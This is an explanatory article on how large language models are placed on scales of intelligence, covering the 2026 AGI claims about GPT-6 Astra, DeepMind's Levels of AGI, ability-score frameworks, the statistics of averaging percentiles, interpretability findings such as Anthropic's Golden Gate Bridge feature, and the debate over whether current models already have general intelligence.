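# Placing large language models on a scale of intelligence, and what evidence from their internals adds

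## What it means to place a language model on a scale of intelligence

A large language model is an AI system that produces text by predicting it piece by piece; ChatGPT and Claude both run on such models. Placing one on a scale of intelligence means claiming that it stands at a given point on a stated scale, such as expert-level performance or artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI roughly means AI with broad, human-like competence, but definitions vary. Researchers, companies and philosophers all make placements, but they disagree about what a placement measures. Most of them argue from behaviour, meaning what a model does on tests and at work. Interpretability, a younger field, tries to explain that behaviour from the model's internal activity. They also disagree about whether interpretability findings should change a placement.

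### The claims of September 2026

OpenAI released a model named GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, reported that the company's president, Greg Brockman, closed his briefing for journalists with the words "Welcome to the AGI era." Brockman said he personally believed that OpenAI had reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), but he left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. He added that AGI had come in bits and pieces, though he had once expected a single big moment, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*.

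Three days later Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on social media that AGI had arrived. *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (Revell, 2026) tied his statement to Astra's release. Huang had made the same announcement in March, citing the popularity of AI agents (TechSpot, *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*). OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 of Nvidia's processors. Huang's claim could still be true, but Nvidia's commercial interest in it is a good reason to ask for a test.

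On September 10 the AGI Society, which runs a conference and a journal in the field, pointed out in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) that neither man's statement came with a definition, a test or a threshold of evidence. So it collected the tests that researchers had proposed over the decades and compared Astra's results with them. The oldest is Alan Turing's Imitation Game of 1950, which a machine passes if its conversation is as good as a person's. A machine passes the Lovelace Test if it creates something that its designers cannot explain by how they designed it. Much more recently, Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage proposed ten very different tasks, and they would count success on eight of them as strong evidence of generality.

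Astra's results on recent benchmarks varied widely. The society listed 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4 (a set of very hard mathematics problems), 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 (which tests computer use), and 41.4% on AutomationBench. For the Imitation Game and the Lovelace Test, it had evidence only from earlier GPT models, and for some other proposed dimensions it had no direct evaluation of Astra. It found that no empirical test for AGI is generally accepted, and that this problem is older than the current models. Neither Brockman and Huang nor their critics therefore had an agreed test to cite.

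### What a placement has to specify

Before anyone can check a placement, its author has to choose what to grade, on which scale, and by what evidence.

A grade may apply to a bare model or to a whole system. A bare model is a very large file of numbers together with the arithmetic for using them. In practice it runs inside a harness, the software that supplies it with memory, tools and instructions, and the harness can change the result a great deal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% in one harness and 99.9% in another on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games. One system can also easily be credited with another's work. Within days of the September claims, OpenAI announced a proposed proof for the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The AGI Society observed that a stronger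 internal model had produced the proof, that Astra's role was to formalise and verify it, and that independent scrutiny was still to come. If the proof holds, it is good evidence about what OpenAI's systems can do together and much weaker evidence about Astra. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, Brockman left open which model his claim was about, allowing that the model to cross most people's threshold might be Astra, the one before it or the next one.

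The choice of scale raises harder questions. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as autonomous systems that do better than people at most economically valuable work, and OpenAI has also spoken of systems "generally smarter than humans". Rebecca Johnson, a specialist in AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, criticised both definitions in Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026). What counts as economically valuable depends on wages, regulation and what a society chooses to reward, so the charter's threshold could change without any change in the machine. She asked which humans the second definition refers to, at what tasks, and with what tools and memory.

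A scale may also combine breadth and level of ability, which vary separately. Musser explains in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* that a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were barely articulate but general. Some people use "AGI" to mean breadth, others to mean a high level of ability, and a few to mean consciousness. Musser writes that by some older definitions AGI arrived several years ago, and by others today's systems still lack essential faculties.

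The advisory firm Forrester made a more checkable claim. Its *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* (2026) places Astra "in the right harness" at "competent AGI", the first of four stages, under a definition the firm had published thirteen months earlier. The scale may be a poor one, but the claim specifies which system is being rated and what threshold it must meet.

The evidence is usually test scores. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, told Information Age that ARC-AGI-3 measures one specific part of general intelligence, and that there will probably never be a single test for it because it is general. Johnson went further, saying that a high score establishes strong performance on that benchmark but cannot by itself show that a system has entered a different category of intelligence. Her objection would apply to an even higher score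 too.

### Scales that order and scales that measure distance

Some scales only put systems in order. Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI uses ranks such as "emerging", "competent" and "expert", where a higher rank means better performance but doesn't specify how much better. On an interval scale, equal distances represent equal differences in what is measured. For temperature in degrees Celsius, for example, the step from 10 to 20 degrees is as large as the step from 20 to 30.

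The type of scale determines what arithmetic makes sense. Suppose an ordering scale has ranks 1 to 5, and two systems take tests in two fields. System A earns ranks 1 and 5, an average of 3, and System B earns 3 and 4, an average of 3.5. The numerals only label an order, so we could rename the top rank 10 without changing that order. A would then average 5.5 while B stayed at 3.5, so we can't use the averages to tell which system is better. On an interval scale, we can choose only the zero point and the size of the unit. Changing them turns every score *x* into *ax* + *b*, with *a* positive, which cannot reverse a comparison of averages.

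Many published scores look like the second sort of scale, but it isn't clear that they are. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) sets the standard as the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It adapts human psychological tests for ten domains, including reasoning, memory and perception, and scores OpenAI's GPT-4 at 27% and its successor GPT-5 at 57%. The paper presents these figures as measures of both progress and the remaining gap, which treats distances between scores as meaningful. But the 30-point difference between the two models is a distance in intelligence only if a point for memory is worth as much as a point for reasoning, and a point near the top of a domain is worth as much as one near the bottom. Adding up the scores assumes both conditions and cannot show that they hold. The total also hides what the paper calls a "jagged" profile, strong in domains that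 depend on knowledge and very weak in long-term memory storage, so two systems with the same total could have few strengths in common.

### How a language model works

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model turns each token of the input into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a series of layers. Each layer combines the lists with a much larger set of numbers, called weights, mostly by multiplication and addition. In ordinary use, the weights stay the same from one conversation to the next. The intermediate results, called activations, change with every input. The last layer produces a probability for each token in the vocabulary. After "The best pet is a", "dog" might get a high probability and "cat" a somewhat lower one. The software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again.

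Training sets the weights. A program feeds the model enormous amounts of text and checks, at each position, what probability *p* the model gave to the token that came next. The penalty is −log *p*, which is about 0.7 when *p* is one half and about 4.6 when *p* is one in a hundred. The program then adjusts all the weights slightly to lower the penalty, and repeats this many times. Later stages of training adjust the weights to make helpful answers and correct solutions more likely.

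Engineers don't write facts about bridges or rules for addition into a language model. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) put it in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, the builders specify how a model learns but not what it learns. They can read every weight and activation exactly, but the numbers aren't labeled with what they represent. The result is what the survey calls the interpretability gap, the difference between what models can do and what anyone knows about how they do it.

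The training task doesn't settle the matter either. A system could in principle predict text by keeping a gigantic tally of which words follow which, or it could learn something about the subjects the text describes. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that real models do some of both, and that one has to ask which kind of mechanism handles a given task. Answering that question requires looking at the model's activations.

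### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

Researchers were examining the insides of neural networks long before language models became useful. Much of the work between 2016 and 2019 relied on probes, which are small classifiers that researchers train on a model's activations to see whether they can recover information such as a word's grammatical category or the length of the sentence. A researcher could train a probe to tell from the activations alone whether a passage mentions the Golden Gate Bridge. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain that information, but it may play no part in what the model writes. Barez and colleagues therefore urge care over what the presence of information can prove.

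An experiment from May 2024 went a step further, with that very bridge. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, studied Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model made by their employer, Anthropic. They trained a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite the model's activations as a sum of a few patterns drawn from a very long list:

*x* ≈ *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + *f*₃*d*₃ + …

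Here *x* is the activity at one place in the model, each *d* is a fixed pattern across many neurons, and each *f* is the strength of that pattern for a given input. For any one input, nearly all the strengths are zero. A pattern that stands for something is called a feature. The researchers found millions of features, including one that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge.

Anthropic's Golden Gate Bridge feature responded to the bridge's English name, to phrases such as "the colored bridge in SF", to pictures, and to passages about the bridge in Japanese, Chinese and Greek. A feature for bridges in general, or for famous landmarks, would respond to the same inputs, so Anthropic also tested whether this one was specific. Beckmann and Queloz report that it activated most strongly only when the Golden Gate Bridge was present, though similar bridges or other sights in San Francisco might activate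 it weakly. The name therefore fits the strong activations best. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a reader's notes on the paper, objects that most of the time when the feature is active, the text has nothing to do with the bridge, and that such labels can therefore give a false sense of security.

The evidence so far was a correlation between a pattern and a topic. The researchers next intervened, changing the model's internal activity to see how its behaviour changed. They held the feature at ten times its normal maximum while the model ran. When asked about its physical form, the unaltered model had replied that it had none because it was an artificial intelligence. The altered model replied "I am the Golden Gate Bridge" and went on to describe its orange colour, towers and suspension cables. It also brought up the bridge in conversations on other subjects. Anthropic let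 the public talk to this version for a short time, and its announcement, *Golden Gate Claude*, explains that a feature's strength can be lowered as well as raised.

The intervention is better evidence than the correlation because the feature could have accompanied talk of the bridge while other parts of the model produced the output. In the intervention, the question and the weights stayed the same and only the feature's strength changed, so that change must have caused the new answer. Beckmann and Queloz take the feature to be a functional analogue of a concept, one that brings many descriptions of a thing together and also affects what the model says. However, ten times the normal maximum is far outside the model's ordinary range, and a feature that can take over the output at that strength may contribute little at its usual one. Switching the feature off and checking whether the model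 can still answer questions about the bridge would test its everyday role more directly.

A feature is only part of a mechanism. A circuit is a set of connected features or components that together carry out a computation, such as the steps from "What's the orange bridge in SF called?" to the word "Golden". To show that a circuit exists, researchers have to intervene at several points and trace how each change affects later steps.

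Claude 3 Sonnet is now an old model, and the methods have since advanced. In July 2026 Anthropic described a test in which it told Claude to think about the Golden Gate Bridge while copying out an unrelated sentence. According to Axios' *Anthropic says Claude has carved out its own space to ponder* (2026), "bridge" and "California" both appeared in a part of the internal activity that the company calls J-Space. Findings like these give some evidence of how a model handles a topic, but they don't measure how intelligent it is, since a weak model and a strong one could both have a feature for a bridge.

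### Positions and points of dispute

Some researchers grade models by comparing their performance with people's, and some hold that current models already have general intelligence. Others would grade a system by how efficiently it learns something new. Still others think that how a system produces an answer matters as well as the answer, and some deny that intelligence has a single scale. They disagree about whether a test score means the same for a model as for a person, what researchers have found inside models, how much of a model those findings explain, and whether any such finding could raise or lower a model's place on the scale.

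## Grading models by their performance against people

Several of the best-known scales compare what a model can do with what people can do, regardless of how the model does it. We often judge people the same way, as when a driving examiner watches a candidate drive without asking what is going on in the candidate's brain.

### The case for ignoring mechanism

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, the paper that introduced Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI, argue for grading models by their performance. They agree with Turing that whether a machine can think is a separate question from what it can do. Its abilities are much easier to measure and matter more for its effects on the world. If a model could do everything an accountant does, equally well and for less money, accountants would face the same competition whether it reasoned as they do or in a very different way.

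Scales based on mechanism also have practical problems. Researchers have no agreed method for telling whether a machine is conscious, so nobody could apply a scale that required consciousness. Anyone using a scale that required brain-like learning would have to explain away the success of language models, which don't learn as people do. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) note in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a later paper from Google DeepMind, that developers often keep the inner workings of new systems to themselves. A critic or regulator can still test such a system without seeing its mechanism.

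Morris and colleagues allow in a footnote that interpretability research may one day supply measures of process, and that future definitions of AGI might use them. Their objection to defining AGI by process is therefore partly practical, and it could weaken as the research improves. The case for grading by performance also depends on tests measuring the abilities they are named after, which is disputed.

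### Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI

Morris and colleagues reviewed nine definitions of AGI and concluded that a useful one should cover both how well a system performs and how wide a range of tasks it can do. The tasks should be non-physical, realistic and valued by people. The definition should be based on what a system could do, whether or not anyone has deployed it. They also wanted stages instead of a single endpoint, like the 0 to 5 scale for self-driving cars.

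The paper's scale has two axes. Performance is how well a system does a task compared with people. Generality is the range of tasks on which it reaches a given standard, and the scale divides it into "narrow" and "general". A general system handles a wide range of non-physical tasks, including metacognitive ones such as learning a new skill or knowing when to ask for help. The examples below come from the paper and date from 2023.

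| Level | Standard of performance | Narrow examples | General examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator software | People doing small online jobs through Amazon Mechanical Turk |
| 1: Emerging | Equals or slightly beats an unskilled person | SHRDLU, a rule-based program from 1971 | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None yet |
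| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None yet |
| 4: Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None yet |
| 5: Superhuman | Beats everyone | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None yet |

A system at the 90th percentile does better than 90% of the comparison group. From the Competent level upwards, that group contains only adults who have the skill being tested, so a test of English writing compares the system with people who are literate and fluent in English. AlphaFold is superhuman but narrow, because it does one task, predicting the shapes of proteins, better than the world's top scientists. To be placed at a level as a general system, a model must meet that level's standard on most cognitive tasks, and it may do much better on some.

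In September 2023 Morris and colleagues judged the leading chatbots Competent at a few tasks, such as writing short essays and simple coding. They judged them only Emerging at most tasks, including mathematics and getting facts right, so the overall placement was "Emerging AGI". That placement is now out of date, and mathematics is among the strongest areas today, as Astra's FrontierMath result shows.

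The authors do not seem to have placed any later model. Their revised text renames level 4, formerly "Virtuoso", but keeps the same chatbots at Emerging and still marks Competent AGI as "not yet achieved". Two of them, Morris and Allan Dafoe, returned to the subject in January 2026 with *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026), which scored two of Google's Gemini models on a pair of tests without assigning either a level. A third author, Shane Legg, put the odds of "minimal AGI" by 2028 at 50%, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*. He evidently thought it had not arrived, but he was using a new scale, on which minimal AGI means handling the cognitive tasks that most people typically perform. All of this came before Astra. Forrester's placement of Astra at "competent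 AGI" uses the authors' word "competent" without applying their scale.

Morris and colleagues set percentiles but did not say which tasks count, what share of them a system must pass, or whether some are compulsory. They thought the share would be very high but probably not 100%, because people are generally intelligent and nobody is good at everything. They described the properties a benchmark should have, including a way for testers to keep adding new tasks, but did not propose one. Showing that a system has not reached a level is easier than showing that it has, since a critic only has to find tasks that people can typically do and the system can't.

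The level also describes what a system could do at its best. Morris and colleagues rated the image generator DALL-E 2 as Expert because its pictures were better than most people can draw. They added that it might be only Competent in practice, because most users found it hard to write the instructions that got the best results.

### Degrees of generality

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, object to the division into narrow and general. Generality comes in degrees, they argue, and a forecaster who wants to know what a system will do to the economy needs to know how general it is. They propose five grades, above a zero grade for a system that can't do any task:

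- **G.1:** The system masters one specific task and can't transfer the skill even to a close relative. AlphaGo, which plays only Go, is at this grade.
- **G.2:** It masters a set of closely related tasks. Waymo's self-driving car is here, because driving involves a bundle of them.
- **G.3:** It works across domains that call for different abilities, such as language, logic and creativity.
- **G.4:** It works across the majority of human cognitive domains.
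- **G.5:** It can do the entire suite of human cognitive tasks.

This objection applies more to DeepMind's table than to its definition. Morris and colleagues define generality as a range of tasks, which can be wider or narrower, but their table has only two columns for it. A chess program that also played draughts and a program that handled half of all office work would each have to go in one column or the other.

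The five grades are vague about performance, however. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel use words such as "mastery" and "successfully" without attaching a percentile to them. They give ChatGPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet the same grade, G.3, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet is a later and more capable model and they rated it with its tools switched on. Their framework distinguishes the two systems through separate ratings for autonomy, effect on the environment and the complexity of the goals a system can pursue. The step from G.3 to G.4 also depends on counting domains, but they don't list which domains to count. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria and benchmarks, presents the two schemes side by side, one as a measure of minimum performance and the other as a measure of the number and variety of tasks mastered. A good placement would probably need both measures.

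### Ten abilities at ten points each

Neither scheme specifies which abilities to test. *A Definition of AGI*, released in October 2025 by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and 32 co-authors, takes its list from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory in psychology. That theory is based on more than a century of factor analysis, a statistical method for finding groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well or badly. Each group suggests an underlying ability. The theory places narrow abilities, such as working out a hidden rule from examples, within broad ones, such as reasoning. Since the late 1990s, publishers have used it to revise almost all the major intelligence tests that clinicians give to one person at a time.

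Hendrycks and his co-authors chose ten broad abilities and gave each a tenth of the total, in order to reward breadth.

| Ability | What the tests ask for | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Comprehension, composition, correct usage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic through to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Deduction, finding rules, planning, working out what others believe | 0 | 7 |
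| Working memory | Holding and updating words, sounds and images | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Keeping new facts, stories and procedures | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Producing ideas fluently, recalling facts without inventing any | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Recognising, reasoning about and making images | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm, musical judgement | 0 | 6 |
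| Speed | Reaction times, fast reading, quick sums | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

Many of the questions are easy for people, such as what happens if you drop a glass bottle on concrete, or what the net force is on an object moving at constant velocity (zero). Each ability's points are divided among narrower abilities. General knowledge, for example, is split into five subjects worth two points each. Testing narrow abilities separately makes it harder for a system's strengths to mask its weaknesses, as they might on a broad task that several strategies can solve.

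The framework specifies tasks rather than a fixed set of questions. Anyone can assess a model by hand and add the best tests available at the time, so it should stay useful longer than an ordinary benchmark. But two assessors may pick different questions and get different scores for the same model.

Mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning and auditory processing account for 19 of the 30 points that separate the two models. Speed and both kinds of long-term memory account for none. Equal weights also limit how much any one weakness can lower the total score, so a system that cannot store any new memories could still score 90%.

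In August 2026 the project's website, also titled *A Definition of AGI*, still listed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. In *Do we already have AGI?*, an essay on the models of early 2026, the writer Benjamin Todd expected GPT-5.4 in a suitable harness to do better, especially on memory, but doubted that it would reach 100% on every ability. He also suspected that even a model with a perfect score would fall short of AGI, because some abilities are hard to test. Todd follows the field closely, but these are his guesses, not measured scores.

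### Profiles in place of a level

In Google DeepMind's framework of March 2026, Burnell and colleagues, including Morris, Dafoe and Legg, drop the single result and list ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition, and executive functions such as planning and self-control. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the basic ones.

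Unlike the list in *A Definition of AGI*, this one omits speed and treats memory as a single faculty. Speed depends partly on hardware and network connections, so Burnell and colleagues would measure it separately. Following the principle of ignoring mechanism, they don't divide memory into short-term and long-term, because that split describes the human brain and may not describe a machine.

Burnell and colleagues then describe three steps. First, testers give the system many tasks for each faculty. The tasks should vary in format and difficulty, and they should be held out, meaning kept private so that no model can have trained on them. An independent party should also audit them. Second, a large sample of people does the same tasks under the same conditions. The sample should match the demographics of the adult population, except that everyone in it has at least finished upper secondary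 school, the equivalent of an American high school. Third, the testers work out what percentage of those people the system beats on each faculty and plot the ten results as a profile. They should give a margin of uncertainty for every result, partly because a model can give very different answers to the same question on different attempts.

According to Burnell and colleagues, a system that falls below the median on even one of the ten faculties has a significant weakness and will probably struggle with some real work. A system that beats the median on all ten can match at least half the sample on each faculty. They would want further scrutiny even for a system at the 99th percentile on all ten, because no practical sample captures everything that people can do.

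Burnell and colleagues illustrate their method with profiles of three hypothetical systems. They did not grade a real one, and could hardly have done so, because by their account good tests are scarce for attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition, and many of the good tests for other faculties are public. They were working with academic researchers to build private tests.

*Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models* (May 2026) reports how generative models scored on tests that have human norms. The models scored at or above the 98th percentile on verbal comprehension and working memory, and consistently below the 1st on perceptual reasoning. This is strong evidence that the models' abilities are uneven, but weak evidence of how far they are from people at either end. A test designed for people runs out of hard questions near the top and easy ones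 near the bottom, so a model slightly better than nearly everyone can get the same score as one that is vastly better. The researchers therefore built new tasks whose difficulty continues well past human limits.

The working-memory result also looks odd next to GPT-5's score of 4 out of 10 for the same ability. Part of the gap may come from comparing different models, but much of it probably comes from the tests, because *A Definition of AGI* includes memory for voices, images and long videos in working memory.

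### One model, three levels

A profile leaves the reader to decide what to do with unequal scores. Imagine a model that stands at the 95th percentile of skilled adults on nine abilities and at the 20th on memory. Its level on DeepMind's scale depends on how we combine the ten results:

- **By its weakest ability**, it is Emerging, because the 20th percentile is short of the 50th that Competent requires.
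- **By its mean**, it is Competent, because (9 × 95 + 20) / 10 = 87.5.
- **By most of its abilities**, it is Expert, because nine of the ten are above the 90th percentile.

DeepMind's papers support more than one of these answers. The 2023 text requires a minimum performance on *most* tasks, which suggests Expert. But if a system had to pass 95% of an evenly balanced set of tasks, nine abilities out of ten would not be enough, and the model would drop to Emerging. In the 2026 jaggedness paper, Morris and colleagues describe the level as the "floor" of a system's general capability, which also suggests Emerging.

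The best rule depends on what the placement is for. Someone who wants to hand over a whole job should look at the weakest ability, since a brilliant assistant who forgets every instruction by the next morning can't run a long project. Someone with a single task should look only at the abilities that task uses. The mean across abilities is useful for tracking progress across generations of models, but it's hard to think of a practical decision that should depend on it.

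Averaging percentiles is also doubtful because a percentile is only a rank. On most tests, scores cluster in the middle and thin out towards the ends. If they follow a bell curve, moving from the 50th percentile to the 55th takes about 0.13 of a standard deviation, while moving from the 94th to the 99th takes about 0.77, roughly six times as much.

The jaggedness paper avoids this problem by converting each result to a z-score before averaging:

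*z* = (*x* − *μ*) / *σ*

Here *x* is the model's score, *μ* is the human average and *σ* is the human standard deviation. Morris and colleagues suggest limiting the range, for example by treating anything above 3 as 3 and anything below −3 as −3, so that one vastly superhuman result can't outweigh the others.

For the imaginary model, the 95th percentile converts to a *z* of about 1.64 and the 20th to about −0.84. The mean of the ten is 1.40, which corresponds to the 92nd percentile on a single test. This moves the model from Competent to Expert, although its abilities are the same and we are still taking a mean. Even the 92nd is probably too low, because few people are good at everything, so people's averages over ten abilities vary less than their scores on any one of them. If every pair of abilities had a correlation of 0.5, an average of 1.40 would be higher than about 97% of people's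 averages.

An average of z-scores still has to assume, as any total does, that the abilities count equally.

### Which people to compare with

All of these results also depend on the comparison group. Suppose we keep the imaginary model and the percentile cut-offs but replace the skilled adults with a group whose average is one standard deviation lower on every ability, or with one whose average is one standard deviation higher. If the spread stays the same, the results change as follows.

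| Rule | Weaker group | Skilled adults | Stronger group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest ability | 56th percentile, Competent | 20th percentile, Emerging | 3rd percentile, Emerging |
| Mean percentile | 95.3, Expert | 87.5, Competent | 67.0, Competent |
| Most abilities | 99.6th percentile, Exceptional | 95th percentile, Expert | 74th percentile, Competent |

Against the weaker group, the model gains a level under every rule. Against the stronger group, all three numbers fall and the Expert result becomes Competent. Saying that a model has reached "the 95th percentile" therefore means little until we know which people it was compared with.

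The published scales compare models with different groups of people. Morris and colleagues use adults skilled at the task, so the group changes from task to task. Todd defends this choice on the grounds that employers hire specialists rather than people at random. Burnell and colleagues prefer one broad sample for every task, to capture the full range of human ability. The jaggedness paper leaves both options open. Data on average adults are easier to get, but comparison with experts is more informative about risks such as cyberattacks, where the people a model might replace or assist are already experts.

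Comparing models with skilled adults sets a much higher bar than the word "Competent" suggests. A typical nurse is at about the 50th percentile of nurses, but far below the 50th percentile of lawyers at law or of programmers at programming. If the tasks included specialist work, almost no one could reach the median of skilled adults on most cognitive tasks. *A Definition of AGI* explicitly avoids this by requiring abilities that well-educated individuals often have, rather than the combined skills of all of them. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a report on what might follow human-level AI, uses "AGI" for median human performance on most cognitive tasks and equates this with DeepMind's Competent level, even though that level requires the median of *skilled* adults. By the report's standard, the models of June 2026 were already superhuman in many respects "but not yet general enough".

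The comparison group can even change within a single calculation. The jaggedness paper gives figures for Gemini 2.5 Pro. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, the model scored 13.20 against a human average of 6.24 and a standard deviation of 3.5, so *z* was 1.99. On the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, it scored 41% against a human average of 64.2% and a standard deviation of 22.8 points, so *z* was −1.02. The mean of the two is 0.49. The next model, Gemini 3 Pro, had a mean of 1.38, and its two *z*-scores were closer together because it had improved more on the puzzles than on the mathematics. However, Morris and colleagues treat the competition's entrants as experts, while the puzzle figures come from people in general, so the mean combines distances from two different groups. They offer the numbers only to illustrate the method, and the weakness at puzzles was soon out of date. ARC Prize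 reports that on the later ARC-AGI-3, Astra used fewer actions than the median tested person on 96% of levels.

A reader of Todd's essay objected that even the same people's performance varies enormously with the time and tools they are allowed, since a mathematician can do far more with pencil and paper than without, and more still with mathematical software. Morris and colleagues left open which tools people should be allowed and suggested deciding task by task. To judge whether a self-driving car is safe enough, for instance, they might compare it with a driver who has modern safety aids, because that is the realistic alternative.

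Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including its built-in tools, and give the human participants the same tools. This is fair, but it can change what the test measures. For example, if models and people can both search the internet during a test of historical knowledge, the test measures how well they search rather than what they remember.

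## The case that current models already have general intelligence

A model can rank above most people at one task and below most at another, and these percentiles don't settle whether it has general intelligence. *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, an invited comment in *Nature* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026), argued that the leading language models already had general intelligence. Its four authors work in philosophy, linguistics, computer science and data science at the University of California San Diego.

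*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) traces the explicit claim that language models have general intelligence back to *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, in which Bubeck and colleagues reported that GPT-4 could solve new problems in mathematics, coding, medicine and law. Noema's *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* compared the early models to ENIAC, a 1945 computer that was slow and unreliable by later standards but already general-purpose.

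In March 2025 Fortune (2025) reported a survey of researchers by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, in which more than three-quarters of respondents thought that "scaling up current approaches" was unlikely to produce AGI. The survey predates GPT-5 and Astra. It also asked for a forecast about one route to AGI, so it doesn't directly answer the question that Chen and colleagues asked a year later.

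### The argument step by step

1. People have general intelligence. Chen and colleagues take this as given and set aside the view that nobody has it.
2. General intelligence means being able to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. More exactly, it is enough breadth and enough depth. Breadth is ability across fields such as mathematics, language, science, practical reasoning and creative work, and depth is strong performance within them.
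3. Clear cases show roughly how much is enough. A person has general intelligence, and a pocket calculator doesn't, however well it calculates. There is no bright line between them, and any exact threshold would be arbitrary.
4. We credit other people with general intelligence because of how they behave, talk and solve problems, without looking inside their heads. The same kind of evidence should count for a machine.
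5. The leading models do at least as well as people whom we already credit with it, so they have it too.

The standard here is an individual person. Nobody knows everything or can do every cognitive task, so a machine doesn't have to either. Erika Johnson, who wrote about the comment for the University of California, adds that general intelligence need not copy the human brain or exceed human ability. This standard is much lower than the one in DeepMind's scale, which uses skilled adults whom almost no one could match on most tasks. It is also easier to defend, because a test of human-level intelligence that nearly every human fails is probably flawed.

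In *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?*, a discussion on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports, one reader argued that the comparison with humans is too generous to the models. They have far more data, memory and energy than any person, he said, so we should expect more of them. He compared the claim that they have human-level intelligence to firing a projectile from a huge cannon and announcing that we had achieved flight. But his objection is about efficiency, and models can have an ability even if they need more resources than a person to achieve it.

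A critic might find the third step harder to accept than the fourth, because clear cases help most when a new case resembles one of them. A model that is excellent at mathematics but has hardly any long-term memory isn't much like a typical person or a calculator. The closest human case may be someone with a severe memory disorder. David Duffy, commenting on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, compared models to patients with Korsakoff's syndrome, who have trouble remembering earlier conversations. He would still call such patients generally intelligent, and most people would probably agree.

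### Three tiers of evidence

Chen and colleagues sort the evidence into three tiers, each more demanding than the last, rather than relying on a single decisive test. Erika Johnson describes the tiers as follows.

| Tier | Markers | Did the models of early 2026 meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Turing-test | Basic literacy, adequate conversation | Yes |
| Expert | Gold-medal results at olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, competent creative and practical reasoning | Yes |
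| Superhuman | Revolutionary scientific breakthroughs | Not claimed |

Direct evidence for the Turing-test tier comes from a March 2025 study by other researchers at the same university. Judges took GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time, much more often than they did the actual humans. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, the long version of a reply published in *Nature*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus object that much weaker programs, such as the chatbot Eugene Goostman, have reportedly passed by exploiting conversational tricks and gullible judges. That is a good reason not to rest the case on conversation alone, and it is partly why the expert tier exists.

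Quattrociocchi and colleagues doubt the expert evidence too, because benchmarks isolate narrow skills, developers increasingly train models on similar material, and performance can drop in real settings that differ only slightly from the test. They also cite an estimate that AI would raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years. They cite a report that only a minority of firms get meaningful returns from AI, which they find hard to reconcile with general intelligence. The economic evidence is weaker than the point about benchmarks. Businesses can be slow to reorganise around a new technology, and Chen and colleagues regard profitability as a possible result of general intelligence, not a part of it.

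### What the mathematics of autumn 2026 adds

When the comment appeared, there was little evidence for the superhuman tier. AI systems had solved a few of the many open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. A paper quoted on Leiter Reports said that the right expert could easily have dealt with any of the problems it answered. It also said that four earlier AI solutions had turned out to repeat published work. Quattrociocchi and colleagues wrote that some Erdős problems had stayed open because they were obscure. One commenter in the thread saw no evidence that language models could produce original proofs, and no reason to expect any.

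By September 2026, Astra had scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, so the case for models' mathematical ability no longer depended on a few obscure problems. But because the people who set a benchmark already know the answers, even a near-perfect score places a model no higher than the expert tier.

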